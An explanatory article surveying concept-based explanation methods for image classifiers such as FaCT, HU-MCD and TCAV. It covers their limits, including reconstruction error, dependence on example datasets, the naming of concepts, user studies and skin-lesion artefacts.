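Adding the autoencoder to B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. In one example, a network mistook basketball for volleyball. FaCT showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports, while an ordinary heatmap didn't explain the mistake.

Even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output, a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a B-cos unit has weights (0.6, 0.8) and multiplies its weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. If two concepts have activations of 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 5 and the cosine is 1, so the output is 5 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Without the second concept, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.08.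 Removing the second concept therefore lowers the output by 3.92, although its contribution was 3.2.

The contributions are nonetheless a good guide to importance in practice. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the class score fell faster than when they ranked concepts by gradients or Sobol indices. They also found that, in one of the earlier layers, a few concepts contributed to every prediction, and accuracy collapsed without them. Such concepts are important to the network but probably don't help much to explain why one class scored higher than another.

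In one study, 38 volunteers found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than single channels of a B-cos network. Adding heatmaps raised the ratings further, by about half a point out of five for concepts in early layers. Part of that gain may be chance, because the comparison focused on concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and low scores tend to rise when other people rate the same concepts.

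FaCT's explanations apply only to networks built this way. A hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier would have to replace it to get these explanations, and they would describe only the new network.

### What the concepts leave out

For an existing network, the concepts usually reproduce the activations only approximately. When Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied CRAFT's factorisation to the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the relative error was 0.57, where 0 would be a perfect reconstruction. Such an error may change the class score only slightly, but it means the importance scores describe the reconstructed activations rather than the original ones.

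*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a method that also accounts for what the concepts leave out. It cuts 400 images per class into segments with Segment Anything and groups segments with similar activations. Each group defines a concept, which can span several directions in the hidden layer. A remainder holds everything outside the concepts, so the class score, or the list of weights that defines the class, splits exactly into one part for each concept and one for the remainder.

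The split always adds up, however poor the concepts are, because the remainder includes whatever they miss. The share that the concepts cover is therefore the informative number. In the paper's illustration it is 0.66, so about a third of the importance belongs to no concept, which a user who saw only the pictures of wheels and windows wouldn't know.

Masking causes problems here too. To find a segment's activations, HU-MCD has to run the network on the segment alone. It passes the mask through the layers and ignores activations that depend only on hidden pixels, instead of filling the rest of the image with grey. But blurring the segment's edge could erase the round shape of a tyre, while leaving the edge untouched could reveal the object next to it. The researchers therefore let the first layer use a narrow band around each small segment, and shrink any segment that covers more than a quarter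 of the image. They describe this as pragmatic but not flawless.

In the HU-MCD study, 41 people saw a highlighted region and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, the method that HU-MCD builds on. This is strong evidence that people can tell HU-MCD's concepts apart. Some of the advantage probably comes from Segment Anything's outlines, as with segment-based LIME and Explain Any Concept. One of the concepts HU-MCD found for "tailed frog" was a human hand, a likely shortcut that the researchers hadn't specified in advance.

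### Which examples, and whose names?

Explanations based on labelled concepts depend on which images illustrate those concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains the same scene classifier with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. In a simple linear explanation of "hockey arena", the top concepts from ADE20k included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while those from Pascal were a plaything and a road.

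TCAV's concept vectors also changed. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the vectors from the two data sets was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet both sets of vectors recognised their concepts well.

The direction learned for a concept can also respond to other things that appear in the example photographs. Suppose a hidden layer has one unit for dogs and one for grass, and all the example photographs of dogs show them on grass. The linear classifier may learn the direction (0.7, 0.7), which responds to both. If the class score depends only on grass, with a gradient of (0, 1), the derivative along this direction is 0.7, so TCAV would count dogs as important even though the score doesn't depend on them. A similar error may explain why Goyal and colleagues found that TCAV gave colour the maximum score in a network that didn't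 use it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks use the concepts at all, because many concepts are harder to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100%, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while "toilet" scored 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "bathtub" 11.1%. A network that can barely detect bathtubs seems unlikely to recognise bathrooms by them. These scores are grounds for suspicion but not proof, because weak cues can combine into a strong one. For example, a majority vote of five independent detectors that are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time.

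Methods that discover concepts don't need the labelled examples, but someone has to name the concepts they find. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names "red spot" and "black eyes" were their own interpretations of the example images. In another network, they found a channel that detected watermarks in photographs of safes, mops and can openers. The same channel responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, so the name "watermark" would be wrong for those classes, and removing the channel could make the network worse at recognising them.

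Automatic naming has the same weakness. For the misclassified basketball photograph, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues interpreted one concept as a person with a shirt and another as limbs, but a program that matches concepts to common English words labelled them "rugby" and "flexible".

People also struggle with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 crowd workers to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then predict which of four classes the model had chosen. People recognised 72% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, and 57% when they had 32. They predicted the model's choice correctly 65% of the time with 8 concepts and 64% with 32, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts. The limit is based on people's preferences and how well they recognised the concepts, since the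 accuracy of their predictions hardly changed.

In medicine, concepts can be compared with an established vocabulary. Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila (2024), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, applied seven methods to a network that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or benign. One of them, ICE, factorises activations much as CRAFT does. The important concepts it extracted for "benign" included coloured patches and skin hair, which are artefacts of the photographs. Its concepts for "melanoma" were hard to interpret and often matched none of the features dermatologists look for.

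They also tried CME, which translates the network's activations into 25 dermatological concepts and builds a decision tree from them. The tree is easy to read, but none of the concepts covers coloured patches. If the network relied on the patches, the tree could only represent them as dots or streaks, and a doctor might mistake this for sound medical reasoning.
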